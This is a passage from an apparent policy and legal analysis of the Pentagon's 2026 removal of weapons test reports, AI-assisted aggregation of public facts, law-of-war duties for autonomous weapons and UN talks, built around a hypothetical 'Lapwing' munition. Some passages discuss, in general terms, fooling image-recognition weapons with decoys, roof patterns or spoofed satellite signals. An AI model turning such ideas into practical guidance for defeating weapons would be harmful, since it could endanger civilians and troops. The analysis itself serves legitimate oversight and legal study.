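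The armed services still run their own trials. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the people who run these trials "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders usually want the weapon quickly. The office checks their work by approving their test plans and giving its own verdict to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of the law behind the office, the services must give the office their records and let its observers attend tests if it asks.

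DOT&E's most recent public report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), runs to more than 370 pages. In that fiscal year, the office approved 87 test plans and published evaluations of 28 systems. DOT&E judges whether troops can carry out their missions with a weapon (effectiveness), whether the weapon is reliable and safe enough to use (suitability), and whether it can withstand attack (survivability).

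| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

In the nine years before 2025, about half of the systems the office judged did not fully pass on effectiveness, and more than two thirds did not fully pass on survivability. Those numbers are large enough to show a trend, but the numbers for 2025 are too small. In ten of the 28 evaluations that year, the office had too little data to give every verdict.

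These percentages are almost useless to an enemy because the weapons aren't named, but a legislator can still do a good deal with them, starting by asking which weapons failed.

### How much an entry gives away

Most of the report consists of entries on named systems, and the Pentagon's argument concerns these entries. According to FlightGlobal, the 2025 edition disclosed that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a Navy missile that homes in on enemy radars, succeeded against simulated air defences in California. The office expected the main operational test to take place only after the missile had entered service, which the Navy planned for early in fiscal year 2027.

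A senator could use this to ask why the Navy wants to field a missile before knowing whether it works. An enemy radar crew would learn that the missile is not yet reliable, and might take more risks. But the crew could not learn from the score alone how to make the missile miss.

The entry on a new airborne jammer was similar. The office found that the jammer did at least as well as its predecessor against "the threats tested", but was not yet suitable for operations because of poor reliability. The office did not name those threats in this finding, and their names are what an enemy would most like to know.

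Neither system is an autonomous weapon, although a missile that finds radars comes fairly close. The report also covers several uncrewed aircraft. Its two-page entry on Air Launched Effects, a family of drones that Army aircraft release in flight, has room for a verdict and some problems but hardly for a set of test results.

If the Lapwing had gone through this process, its entry might call it partially effective. In 2025, the office attributed some of its partial ratings to poor performance "in some operationally relevant conditions". A committee reading that phrase about the Lapwing would learn that the munition had a problem, but not that the problem involved the sun, tractors or decoys.

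Other remarks could be more revealing. The office often approved test plans only conditionally, and one common reason was that they did not cover enough environments, including arctic and tropical ones. If an entry said this about a named weapon with image-recognition software, it would tell legislators that nobody knew how the weapon behaved in snow, but it would also show an enemy where to start looking for failures. The Marines found the faults in DARPA's sensor in a similar way, by considering what it had been trained on.

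Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the office had already removed most of what once made the reports informative. He said readers of earlier reports could tell which weapons were winners and which were losers. If he is right, the recent reports were less useful to an enemy than the Pentagon suggests, and the public lost less when they disappeared. The older, franker reports are a greater loss, but they may also carry a greater risk if the weapons they describe are still in service.

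### Earlier restrictions

The Pentagon had taken the reports offline before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who then ran the office, later told the Center for Public Integrity that "the thinking was, why advertise that our weapons don't work". Anyone could still ask for a printed copy, as reporters did, and two watchdog groups put material from the report on their own websites. An enemy could presumably have read it there, so the restriction mostly made the report less convenient to obtain. Christie came to favour putting the reports back online, and the office eventually did.

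In 2018 the office planned a classified version of the report, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, warned that the public would lose access. Under a different plan in December 2021, the office would write a fuller edition for officials and Congress, marked as controlled unclassified information, and a less detailed one for everyone else. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, urged Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, to reverse the decision. She feared that the missing details would make it harder to get weapons fixed. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon dropped the plan after a public backlash.

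The 2021 plan was milder than the 2026 withdrawal because it kept a public edition and let officials remove a sensitive sentence without removing the whole report.

### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink. Military Times reports that his memo cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractors' support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. By September the number of posts had risen to 45. The unit-by-unit figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO-26-108859, 2026), the GAO audit that Congress asked for, add up to only 89 posts before the cut. The initial reduction was about two thirds or three quarters, depending on which starting figure is used.

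The cuts affected some kinds of expertise more than others. By January 2026, land warfare had gone from 19 posts to five, while the cyber programme had recovered to nine of its previous ten. The office abolished a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, a worrying loss for anyone who wants independent testers to understand AI.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it counted at a different time. GAO also found that the office's staff had lost access to their central store of test data for about two months because the contract to manage it had stopped. Less secure office space made it harder to work on classified programmes.

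The Pentagon has a fast route for buying new technology, called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using it, and this may be the most important figure for autonomous weapons. The office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

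Hegseth defended the general policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point about drones. If a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for about two weeks, a year-long test may come too late to be useful. But this is an argument for faster tests, and it does not explain why the public should not see the results.

Congress had also ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation was affecting its testing, but had not received the report by May 2026.

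### The withdrawal and the law

Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg story, reports that Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal. The office moved the reports to a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, the identity card issued to soldiers, Pentagon civilians and some contractors. Journalists and academics don't normally have one.

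Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a Democrat, demanded an explanation in their letter of 12 August. They argued that for more than 40 years Congress had intended the public to have an unclassified report. Under the law that governs the office, if the director's report is classified or controlled, Congress must also receive a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The duty to provide an unclassified version dates from 1994, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US statutes.

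This law requires the director to send the report to Congress but does not require publication. POGO also cites a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post its required reports to Congress on a public website. It argues that together the two laws appear to forbid the withdrawal. The argument seems strong, especially for future reports. For old ones, a government lawyer might reply that the Pentagon met its duty on the day it posted them, though the duty would mean little if officials could meet it by posting a report briefly and then removing it.

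In its public answer, the Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture" but did not address the statutes. An official who spoke anonymously to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would appear only on the restricted network. Warren and Norcross had asked the Pentagon to explain by 26 August what analysis the decision was based on and when the reports would return.

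Critics suspected another motive. In the same month, the Pentagon stopped the GAO from releasing a report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled unclassified information. POGO's *Administration's Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops* connects the withdrawal with a Pentagon proposal to refuse more requests for public records. Grazier went further and called the secrecy "proof positive that the weapons that we're producing are garbage". The secrecy doesn't prove that, since a government might hide the faults of good weapons too, but the timing makes it harder to accept that security was the only reason.

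The office also handled the removal badly, taking down the links to the reports but leaving many of the files on the Pentagon website. On 17 August, more than two weeks later, POGO found that anyone who knew a file's address, or could find it with a search engine, could still open it. POGO then put copies of everything it found in its own archive.

It also collected the office's oversight lists, which are harder to find because the office issues them irregularly. Viewing the latest list now requires an access card. The Pentagon's argument is weakest for these lists, because they mainly name the programmes that independent testers are watching and contain no test results. Without access to them, outsiders cannot easily notice when a weapon is removed from the list.

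### The position in December 2026

Congress has begun to respond through the annual defence bill. POGO recounts that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days before the withdrawal, and that the Senate's version did not reach the floor. In the June House text, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, section 212 was headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, adds the words "availability of annual reports" to that heading.

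Somebody therefore added the subject to the bill after the reports disappeared, which suggests that legislators from both parties thought it worth addressing. The bill was not yet law at that date. Another section concerns a repository for test data, which the GAO had said was needed after the office lost access to its contractor's repository.

By law, the office's next annual report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon's decision to publish or withhold it will show whether the aim was to remove old documents or to end the series.

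### The mosaic theory

American officials and judges have argued for half a century about whether harmless facts can become dangerous when combined, usually under the name of the mosaic theory. The theory holds that a government may withhold a fact that is harmless by itself because an enemy could combine it with others. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the CIA to withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on its old mind-control experiments, partly because foreign agencies could identify its sources by combining details that looked trivial. After the September 11 attacks, an appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of hundreds of people it had detained, because a full list might show terrorists how the investigation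 was going.

The theory is plainly true of some facts. Suppose an enemy reads four public documents about the Lapwing:

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The testing office's report, first year | The Lapwing is less effective in some conditions |
| The testing office's report, second year | The army has moved a repeat trial from June to December |
| An army purchasing notice | A request for winter photographs of farm vehicles |
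| A job advertisement from the maker | A vacancy for an engineer with experience of image recognition in low light |

None of these reports reveals the fault on its own, but together they suggest that the Lapwing confuses farm vehicles with targets when the winter sun is low. An enemy could test that guess with a few plywood decoys.

But the two most revealing documents, the purchasing notice and the advertisement, came from outside the testing office. An enemy with only those two would already suspect most of the truth, while the two test reports alone suggest only that the problem is related to the season. The reports do confirm that the fault is serious and not yet repaired. Even so, the army would have protected itself better by rewording the purchasing notice, which it could have done without weakening oversight.

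The standard objection to the mosaic theory is that it has no natural limit. Any fact might be the one an enemy is missing, so an official can use the theory to withhold any fact, and the more harmless the fact looks, the better the theory fits. The official also cannot explain what the facts would reveal together without revealing it, so a judge has little to check. David Pozen, a law professor, made this case in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), arguing that mosaic claims can be impossible to disprove and that judges who defer to them encourage agencies to make more. By its own reasoning, the Pentagon could also remove budget documents, transcripts of hearings, accident reports and its contractors' press releases from public view.

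Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that would itself qualify for classification. They therefore have to identify what the combination reveals. The Pentagon described this kind of danger, but it moved the reports without classifying them, so nobody had to show that they met the test.

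Another difference is that the government here was trying to take back facts it had been publishing for years, while in the well-known court cases it was trying to withhold facts it had not yet released.

### What AI adds

People could combine public facts long before computers helped them. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without advanced scientific training, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from open literature, factory tours and interviews. The government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published a letter from another amateur with similar information.

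AI makes this sort of work much faster. A collection of *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand facts from test reports give 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair and 2,000 hours a year, an analyst would need a little over four years to check them all. A good analyst would skip most of them and would miss some that mattered. A language model can check every pair in a short time, as well as many combinations of three or four facts.

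Experiments have shown that models can make such inferences, though about people and cities instead of weapons. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for each person's location, income and other traits. One user had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre, and the model inferred that the user lived in Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the researchers estimated that using it cost a hundredth as much as human labour. Because the correct answers came from people who had studied the same profiles, the experiment shows that models can do cheaply what people can already do, but it is weaker evidence that they can find what people would miss.

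In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested something closer to what the Pentagon fears. They trained a model on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. No document identified the unnamed city, but the model could then identify it as Paris. It was less reliable when the hidden pattern was more complicated. Models in 2026 are far more capable than those in either experiment, so these results probably understate what an enemy could do now.

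However, a weapon's faults are harder to infer than a person's home town. Anyone can look up where drivers make hook turns, so one odd detail can identify the town. No public reference work connects a delayed winter trial with a particular error in image recognition. The model's output would therefore be guesswork, and may be a long list of plausible weaknesses of which only a few are real. Such a list would mainly help a state that had captured a Lapwing and could test every item.

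The Pentagon's statement, as the press reported it, gave no example of a profile that anyone had compiled. Officials could easily test the claim in private by giving a model all the public material on ten weapons, once with the annual reports and once without them, and asking it to list each weapon's vulnerabilities. People with clearance could then count the correct answers. The Pentagon would have a strong case if the reports raised the number from two to twelve, but hardly any if they raised it from eleven to twelve. Officials could put the details in a secret appendix and show Congress the totals.

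AI also helps the people who check weapons. A committee's staff could have a model read 25 years of reports and find every programme that promised the same repair three years in a row, or every type of drone that nobody had tested in the cold. This used to take months, and few staffs had the time. The withdrawal came just as AI was making the archive much easier to use for oversight.

### Old reports and new ones

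Removing the old reports achieves very little against a serious enemy. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to save them, and at least one probably has. Anyone who didn't can now use POGO's archive. Developers have probably also trained some language models on the reports, since their training data includes large parts of the public internet.

The removal also drew attention to the files. By 5 August, Telyashev's *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет* (2026), an article for Russian readers on the website of the state broadcaster Vesti, had reported the removal and the Pentagon's fear of vulnerability profiles. In a similar case years earlier, the Pentagon deleted an inspector general's report on security flaws in its missile defence network after a magazine had written about it. The magazine had saved a copy, as Truthdig's *Defense Dept. Removes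 Critical Report from Website* reports.

So the removal mostly inconveniences people who never thought of keeping copies, such as local reporters, students and new congressional staff. They can use the archive too, but they have to know it exists and trust that nobody has altered the files.

No enemy has a copy of future reports yet, so if the office withholds an entry on a fault that will take two more years to repair, it may delay an enemy's discovery of that fault. Withholding helps most when a weapon is in use and has an unrepaired flaw. But it also harms oversight most in those cases, because Congress is still paying for the weapon and can still change it. A 2004 report on a vehicle that the Army has since scrapped poses almost no danger and mainly interests people who study how programmes go wrong.

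A single rule for the whole series therefore makes little sense. The law already allows the office to put sensitive findings in a classified report and publish the rest, as Christie pointed out after the first withdrawal. To decide what to cut, the office could attempt the aggregation itself before publishing, by giving a strong model the draft and all other public information about each weapon and checking what the model can infer. If one sentence in the Lapwing's entry allowed the model to find the light fault, the office could reword that sentence and keep the verdict.

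This would not remove the risk. In 2030 an enemy will be able to use a better model to read the 2027 report alongside documents published since, so the office would need to cut somewhat more than its own test suggested.

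## What does the law of war require states to know about these weapons, and to tell others?

The American testing office reports on weapons because Congress requires it to, and Congress could repeal that requirement. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every army. Many of its rules depend on what soldiers know about their weapons before they use them, but far fewer require states to tell anyone else.

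Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not, but lawyers generally regard its core rules on targeting as customary law, which binds those states too.

### The rules for an attack

The rule of distinction allows an army to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal in The Hague judged indiscriminate in 2007 because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. They had fired it from near its maximum range, where it scattered most, so the finding depended on the conditions of use as well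 as the rocket's design. By the same reasoning, the Lapwing could be indiscriminate at dusk even if it is lawful at noon.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander therefore has to estimate the harm in advance, and an average error rate can mislead her badly. Suppose the Lapwing attacks a tractor on one flight in 100, but only in low sun. If a tenth of its flights take place in low sun, its error rate on those flights is one in ten. A commander who plans 20 flights at dusk and knows only the average will expect 0.2 attacks on tractors, when she should expect two.

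The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. A commander who could send either a Lapwing or a remotely piloted drone has to compare them, which requires knowing when each one fails.

The duty to take precautions is the only one of these rules that requires an army to tell civilians anything. The army must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning need not mention any fault in the weapon, so it can partly solve the problem of protecting the farmers without informing the enemy. The army could warn them to keep out of a valley for the whole day, which would reveal nothing about the sun. But the farmers would lose a day's work, and the enemy would learn that an attack was coming.

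All three rules also cover failures that an enemy causes. Kwik and Van Engers write that a commander has to consider which countermeasures are foreseeable and how reliable the weapon is against them. If she expects the enemy to put decoys beside a farmhouse, she has to count the likely harm to the family inside, even though the enemy chose where to put them. So she needs to know the weapon's vulnerabilities as well as its other weaknesses. The law does not punish her for a trick that no reasonable commander would have foreseen.

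### When ignorance makes use unlawful

Kwik and Van Engers argue that an army can break the law by using a weapon it does not understand well enough. They note that armies want autonomy so they can operate in complicated and changing places. Programmers cannot write rules for everything a weapon might meet there, so they turn to machine learning. The resulting software is often opaque, meaning people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. The targeting rules, however, are based on the assumption that the user can foresee the effects of an attack. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations.

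They accept that no weapon has ever been accurate all the time and that a single malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But they cite the view that a weapon is not adequately controllable if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. They expect a commander to have a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation in front of her, without having to study its neural network, and they expect the designers and testers to have reported the weaknesses they found. In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators found that its developers had given too little attention to discovering its weaknesses. The operators therefore didn't know about faults they might have guarded against.

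Here is how the argument might apply to the Lapwing:

| What the army knows | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| It tested the Lapwing in the places and seasons where it will be used, and found no fault | Use is probably lawful, even if a Lapwing later hits a tractor |
| It tested only in summer, but is planning a winter campaign over farmland | Use probably breaches the duty of precautions, because the army has no basis for predicting the results |
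| It knows that the errors occur in low sun, but not why | Use at midday is probably lawful, but use near dusk is hard to defend |
| It knows the error rate at dusk and launches over occupied farms anyway | Use is probably unlawful, and the person who gave the order may have committed a crime |

In the third case the software is still opaque, since nobody can explain the error, but the army can probably use the weapon lawfully at midday. The army mainly needs to be able to predict the weapon's behaviour, and thorough testing can sometimes make up for the lack of an explanation. This fits the philosopher Nathan Wood's view that commanders need to know when a system works but don't need to know how it works.

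Kwik and Van Engers reply, with good reason, that nobody can test a complex system in every situation it might meet. If the Lapwing's makers could explain the low-light fault, they would know where else to look for errors. The disagreement is therefore about how much remaining doubt the law allows. States have not agreed on a numerical standard of reliability, and Kwik and Van Engers urge them to consider what standard they would accept.

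Some defences against an enemy make this legal problem worse. If a Lapwing varied its approach at random or kept learning during a campaign, enemy soldiers would find its habits harder to exploit, but its own commander would also find it harder to predict. Kwik and Van Engers accept that armies may have to stop a weapon learning once it is in service, or remove the randomness, and that this could make it perform worse. An army that gives up these defences has more reason to keep the weapon's habits secret.

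The duty to know continues after an attack. States must act to prevent violations from recurring, so when a Lapwing hits a tractor, the army has to find the cause and either correct it or withdraw the weapon. Finding the cause is difficult with a loitering munition, because the impact destroys most of the evidence. If other weapons use the same software, the army should correct them too.

Kwik and Van Engers also point out that ignorance can protect people from blame. The International Criminal Court normally requires proof that a defendant knew a harmful result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A general who never saw the testers' memo about tractors can say he didn't know about the danger, which would be hard to claim if he had read it. Officials may therefore prefer not to receive such a memo, which is a reason for someone outside the programme to check that it reaches them.

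### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party to review a new weapon while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and whether soldiers can use it within the targeting rules.

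Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, but other states also conduct reviews. The United States has required them under its own policy since 1974. In September 2026, Ukraine's delegate told the UN expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

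When states drafted the article, they recorded that a reviewer should consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. This distinction could matter a great deal for the Lapwing, because encountering decoys is part of its expected use in a war against a competent enemy, not a misuse by the army. A review that ignored decoys would therefore be incomplete.

A review can also end in conditional approval. The reviewer might approve the Lapwing only for use when the sun is well above the horizon, and the army would then put that limit in the operators' instructions. Commanders can follow this simple rule without reading the test results, but anyone who captures the instructions can work out why the limit exists.

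The duty to review weapons covers acquisition, so a state that buys the Lapwing must review it too. It can hardly do this properly without test data from the maker or the first army that used it. If twenty countries buy the munition, reviewers in all twenty have a legal reason to ask about its weaknesses, but the law does not expressly require the seller to answer.

The wording the UN group adopted may also mean that states have more to review. EJIL: Talk! points out that if a sensor or a server counts as part of an autonomous weapon, it could fall under Article 36 even though it is not a weapon by itself.

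### Why the results stay secret

Article 36 requires a state to make a determination but not to publish it. Another article requires parties to tell each other about the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol. This arguably covers their rules for reviewing weapons, but not their findings on particular weapons.

There are several reasons for this silence. A thorough review of the Lapwing would describe the conditions in which it fails, so publishing it would be much like publishing the test results. Governments also tend to keep legal advice confidential, and makers want to protect commercial secrets. These reasons do not apply equally to every weapon. A 1990 US Army legal memorandum approving open-tipped bullets for snipers is public, and an enemy gained little from it, because knowing that a bullet is lawful does not help anyone avoid it.

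Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, wants states to be open about the outcomes of their reviews. Unless states disclose these, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped or restricted an autonomous weapon. Several governments, including those of the United Kingdom and Australia, have publicly described their review procedures but do not routinely publish their findings.

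Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) accept that states will keep reviews of particular weapons confidential, but they want states to share more with each other about how they conduct reviews, including how they test new technologies and what difficulties they meet. For example, an army might share its method for testing the Lapwing's image recognition in different seasons without revealing the result of the winter test.

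States could meet the campaign group's demand by publishing a very short outcome, such as "approved with restrictions". The public would learn that the lawyers had found a problem, while an enemy would learn very little, roughly as much as from a "partially effective" verdict by the American testing office. The restrictions themselves would be far more useful to an enemy. SIPRI's proposal is safer still, but it cannot show whether an army followed its own method. National oversight bodies with access to the findings could check that.

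### The UN talks

The expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed only a weak version of SIPRI's idea. Its December 2025 draft encourages the voluntary exchange of "relevant practices" on legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. An army could refuse to share anything about the Lapwing and still comply with this clause.

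The draft's provisions on knowledge were stronger. Under them, states should use testing, realistic simulations, training and instructions to make sure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This is close to Kwik and Van Engers's argument. States would have to know more about their weapons, but would remain almost entirely free to keep that knowledge to themselves.

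In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that this part of the draft opened by describing the measures as additional to states' legal obligations. The coalition pointed out that parties to the protocol already have a legal duty to review weapons, and it wanted the other measures to become the basis for binding rules too.

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. On 2 September, the British delegate said that the provision on reviews was valuable mainly because it encouraged voluntary exchange, which could build international confidence in the standards states apply. She has a point, since a rival that learns the Lapwing's reviewers always ask for winter tests has some reason to think they take civilian harm seriously. But two armies can use the same checklist and only one may use it honestly, so this confidence would be fragile unless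 states had some way to check each other.

States also argued over how realistic the tests should be. The latest draft had dropped "realistic" before "simulations", and Australia wanted it back. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom asked whether simulations were always necessary, since an army might be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Utrecht University, which spoke as an observer, noted that "variable" no longer appeared before "environments". It warned that an army could then test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions unlike those in which it would use the weapon. Such tests would miss the Lapwing's fault if the army flew it only on summer days.

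The next day's United Nations transcript shows the main objections to the provision on reviews. The United States wanted to delete the word "must" and rejected a requirement to review significant modifications. Türkiye objected to language taken from a treaty it had not joined. The dispute over modifications may matter most for autonomous weapons, because their makers change the software so often. Retraining the Lapwing on winter pictures could fix the tractor fault and introduce a new one, as happened when developers retrained Go programs. Unless the new version is reviewed, the lawyer's approval covers only the old one.

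The group also disagreed over whether these weapons should be predictable and traceable. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, for example from its logs. The United States preferred to delete the sub-paragraph containing these terms, and Israel agreed, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it did not want absolute predictability, but could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. The word "explainable" had already been removed from the draft, which several states regretted.

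The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September and kept the provision on legal reviews. Hours earlier, the United Nations recorded Türkiye's understanding that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own existing obligations. On that reading, the report creates no new duty for states outside the protocol. The report also kept some form of the language on understanding a weapon's limits. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

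The transcripts do not show whether the exchange clause survived the final drafting, or which of the disputed words about testing did. The clause was still in the draft on 2 September, and no delegation singled it out for deletion in the next day's debate. Since it was voluntary and had an exception for national security, an army that wanted to keep its reviews secret would have lost little by accepting it.

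The group dropped a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. A seller following it would have needed to know the weapon's limits before exporting it. Germany, Ireland and others regretted its removal. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

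On 21 November 2026, the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Because the convention works by consensus, any one state can still block a duty to share information about reviews.

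### The duties of an enemy who exploits a weakness

An enemy that discovers the Lapwing's fault is generally allowed to exploit it. The protocol permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so an enemy may put a plywood tank in an empty field to make the army waste munitions. This might even protect civilians, because a Lapwing that hits a decoy cannot hit a tractor.

But the enemy may not use protected signs to deceive the weapon. Suppose the developers have trained the Lapwing never to attack a vehicle marked with a red cross, and the enemy paints red crosses on its tanks. This misuse of the emblem is unlawful whether a person or a camera sees it. If the tank crews use the emblem's protection to kill soldiers, they may also commit perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by betraying his confidence that the law protects someone. Lawyers could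 argue about whether deceiving a machine betrays anyone's confidence.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a deception diverts a weapon onto civilians. Kwik and Van Engers imagine an enemy who disguises himself so that the software will not recognise him as a target, and unwittingly causes it to misclassify a civilian. The army that launched the weapon might argue that the enemy's action broke the chain of responsibility. They think this only shifts the problem to the enemy, who was even less able than the user to foresee how the disguise would affect the software. If the software were easier to interpret, they would more readily blame a user who knew, or should have known, that such behaviour could cause a fatal error and launched anyway. They compare this to a missile that the wind blows into an apartment building, where the person who chose to fire it is still responsible.

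Their reasoning depends on foresight, so it ought to apply also to an enemy who understands the weakness. Suppose a militia learns that a pattern on a lorry's roof makes the Lapwing ignore that lorry and attack the next vehicle on the road. If the militia then uses the pattern while driving in front of a school bus, it cannot say that an attack on the bus was unforeseeable.

The militia's duties depend partly on whether its deception counts as an attack. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which hardly describes painting a roof. Sending a false satellite signal that steers an armed Lapwing into a village is much closer to an attack, because the deceiver has in effect chosen a target for someone else's weapon. If sending the signal is an attack, all the targeting rules apply to the deceiver, and deliberately choosing a village is plainly unlawful. Courts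 have yet to settle the point, but a planned manual on the law applicable to AI in warfare could at least offer an interpretation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik* lists Kwik among the drafters of the manual, a project due to run until 2027.

Even if the deception is not an attack, the law limits it. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. They must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under their control from the effects of enemy attacks, and they may not use civilians as shields. A militia that knew about the tractor fault would probably breach these duties if it put its decoys in a busy farmyard when it could have used an empty field. Its breach would not excuse the army, which would still have to take the farmers into account before launching.

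An army could use this to its advantage by warning the enemy. It might announce that jamming satellite signals near a certain town could cause munitions to fall on the town. The announcement would reveal almost nothing, and an enemy who jammed signals there anyway would find it harder to claim not to have known the risk. But a similar warning about decoys at dusk would show the enemy how to make the army waste its Lapwings, so the army would have good reason not to send it.

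## Who can check a secret weapon without publishing its flaws?

Farmers who live where the Lapwing flies cannot read its test results or legal review, so they depend on people with security clearances to read those documents and act on them. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) explains why this oversight is harder with AI than with older weapons. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, describes one box inside another. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps outsiders from seeing a programme at all. The inner box is the AI model, whose reasoning even insiders often cannot follow. If the Lapwing's makers don't know why it attacks tractors, even a senator with every clearance could not find out.

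*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) identifies the central question of Deeks's book as how to hold the executive branch accountable for its use of AI. Deeks had sketched two remedies in earlier essays. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), she suggested that the riskiest uses of AI could be governed by a law like the one on covert operations, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform Congress's intelligence committees. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she argued that technology companies, allied governments, and American states and cities can sometimes restrain a secret programme because the executive needs their help.

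Both ideas are open to doubt. A president's signature shows who is responsible for a weapon but not whether it works. Congress would have to define "riskiest", and a program small enough to fit inside a drone might not qualify. A company that wants the next contract may keep quiet, as may an ally that wants the weapon. Deeks also describes executive power as still growing, which makes the executive less likely to share what it knows. Neither remedy reveals how the AI itself behaves, which requires someone to test the weapon in the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

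In the United States, four groups can already check autonomous weapons behind closed doors, besides the Pentagon's testing office and its lawyers.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon officials | Test results, design data and legal advice on each weapon | Whatever the Pentagon decides to release |
| Defence committees in Congress | Required reports, waiver notices and closed briefings | Unclassified facts |
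| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records and officials across many programmes | A version that has passed a Pentagon security check |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | The department's own records, unless the secretary blocks an audit | Reports with sensitive passages removed |

### Approval inside the Pentagon

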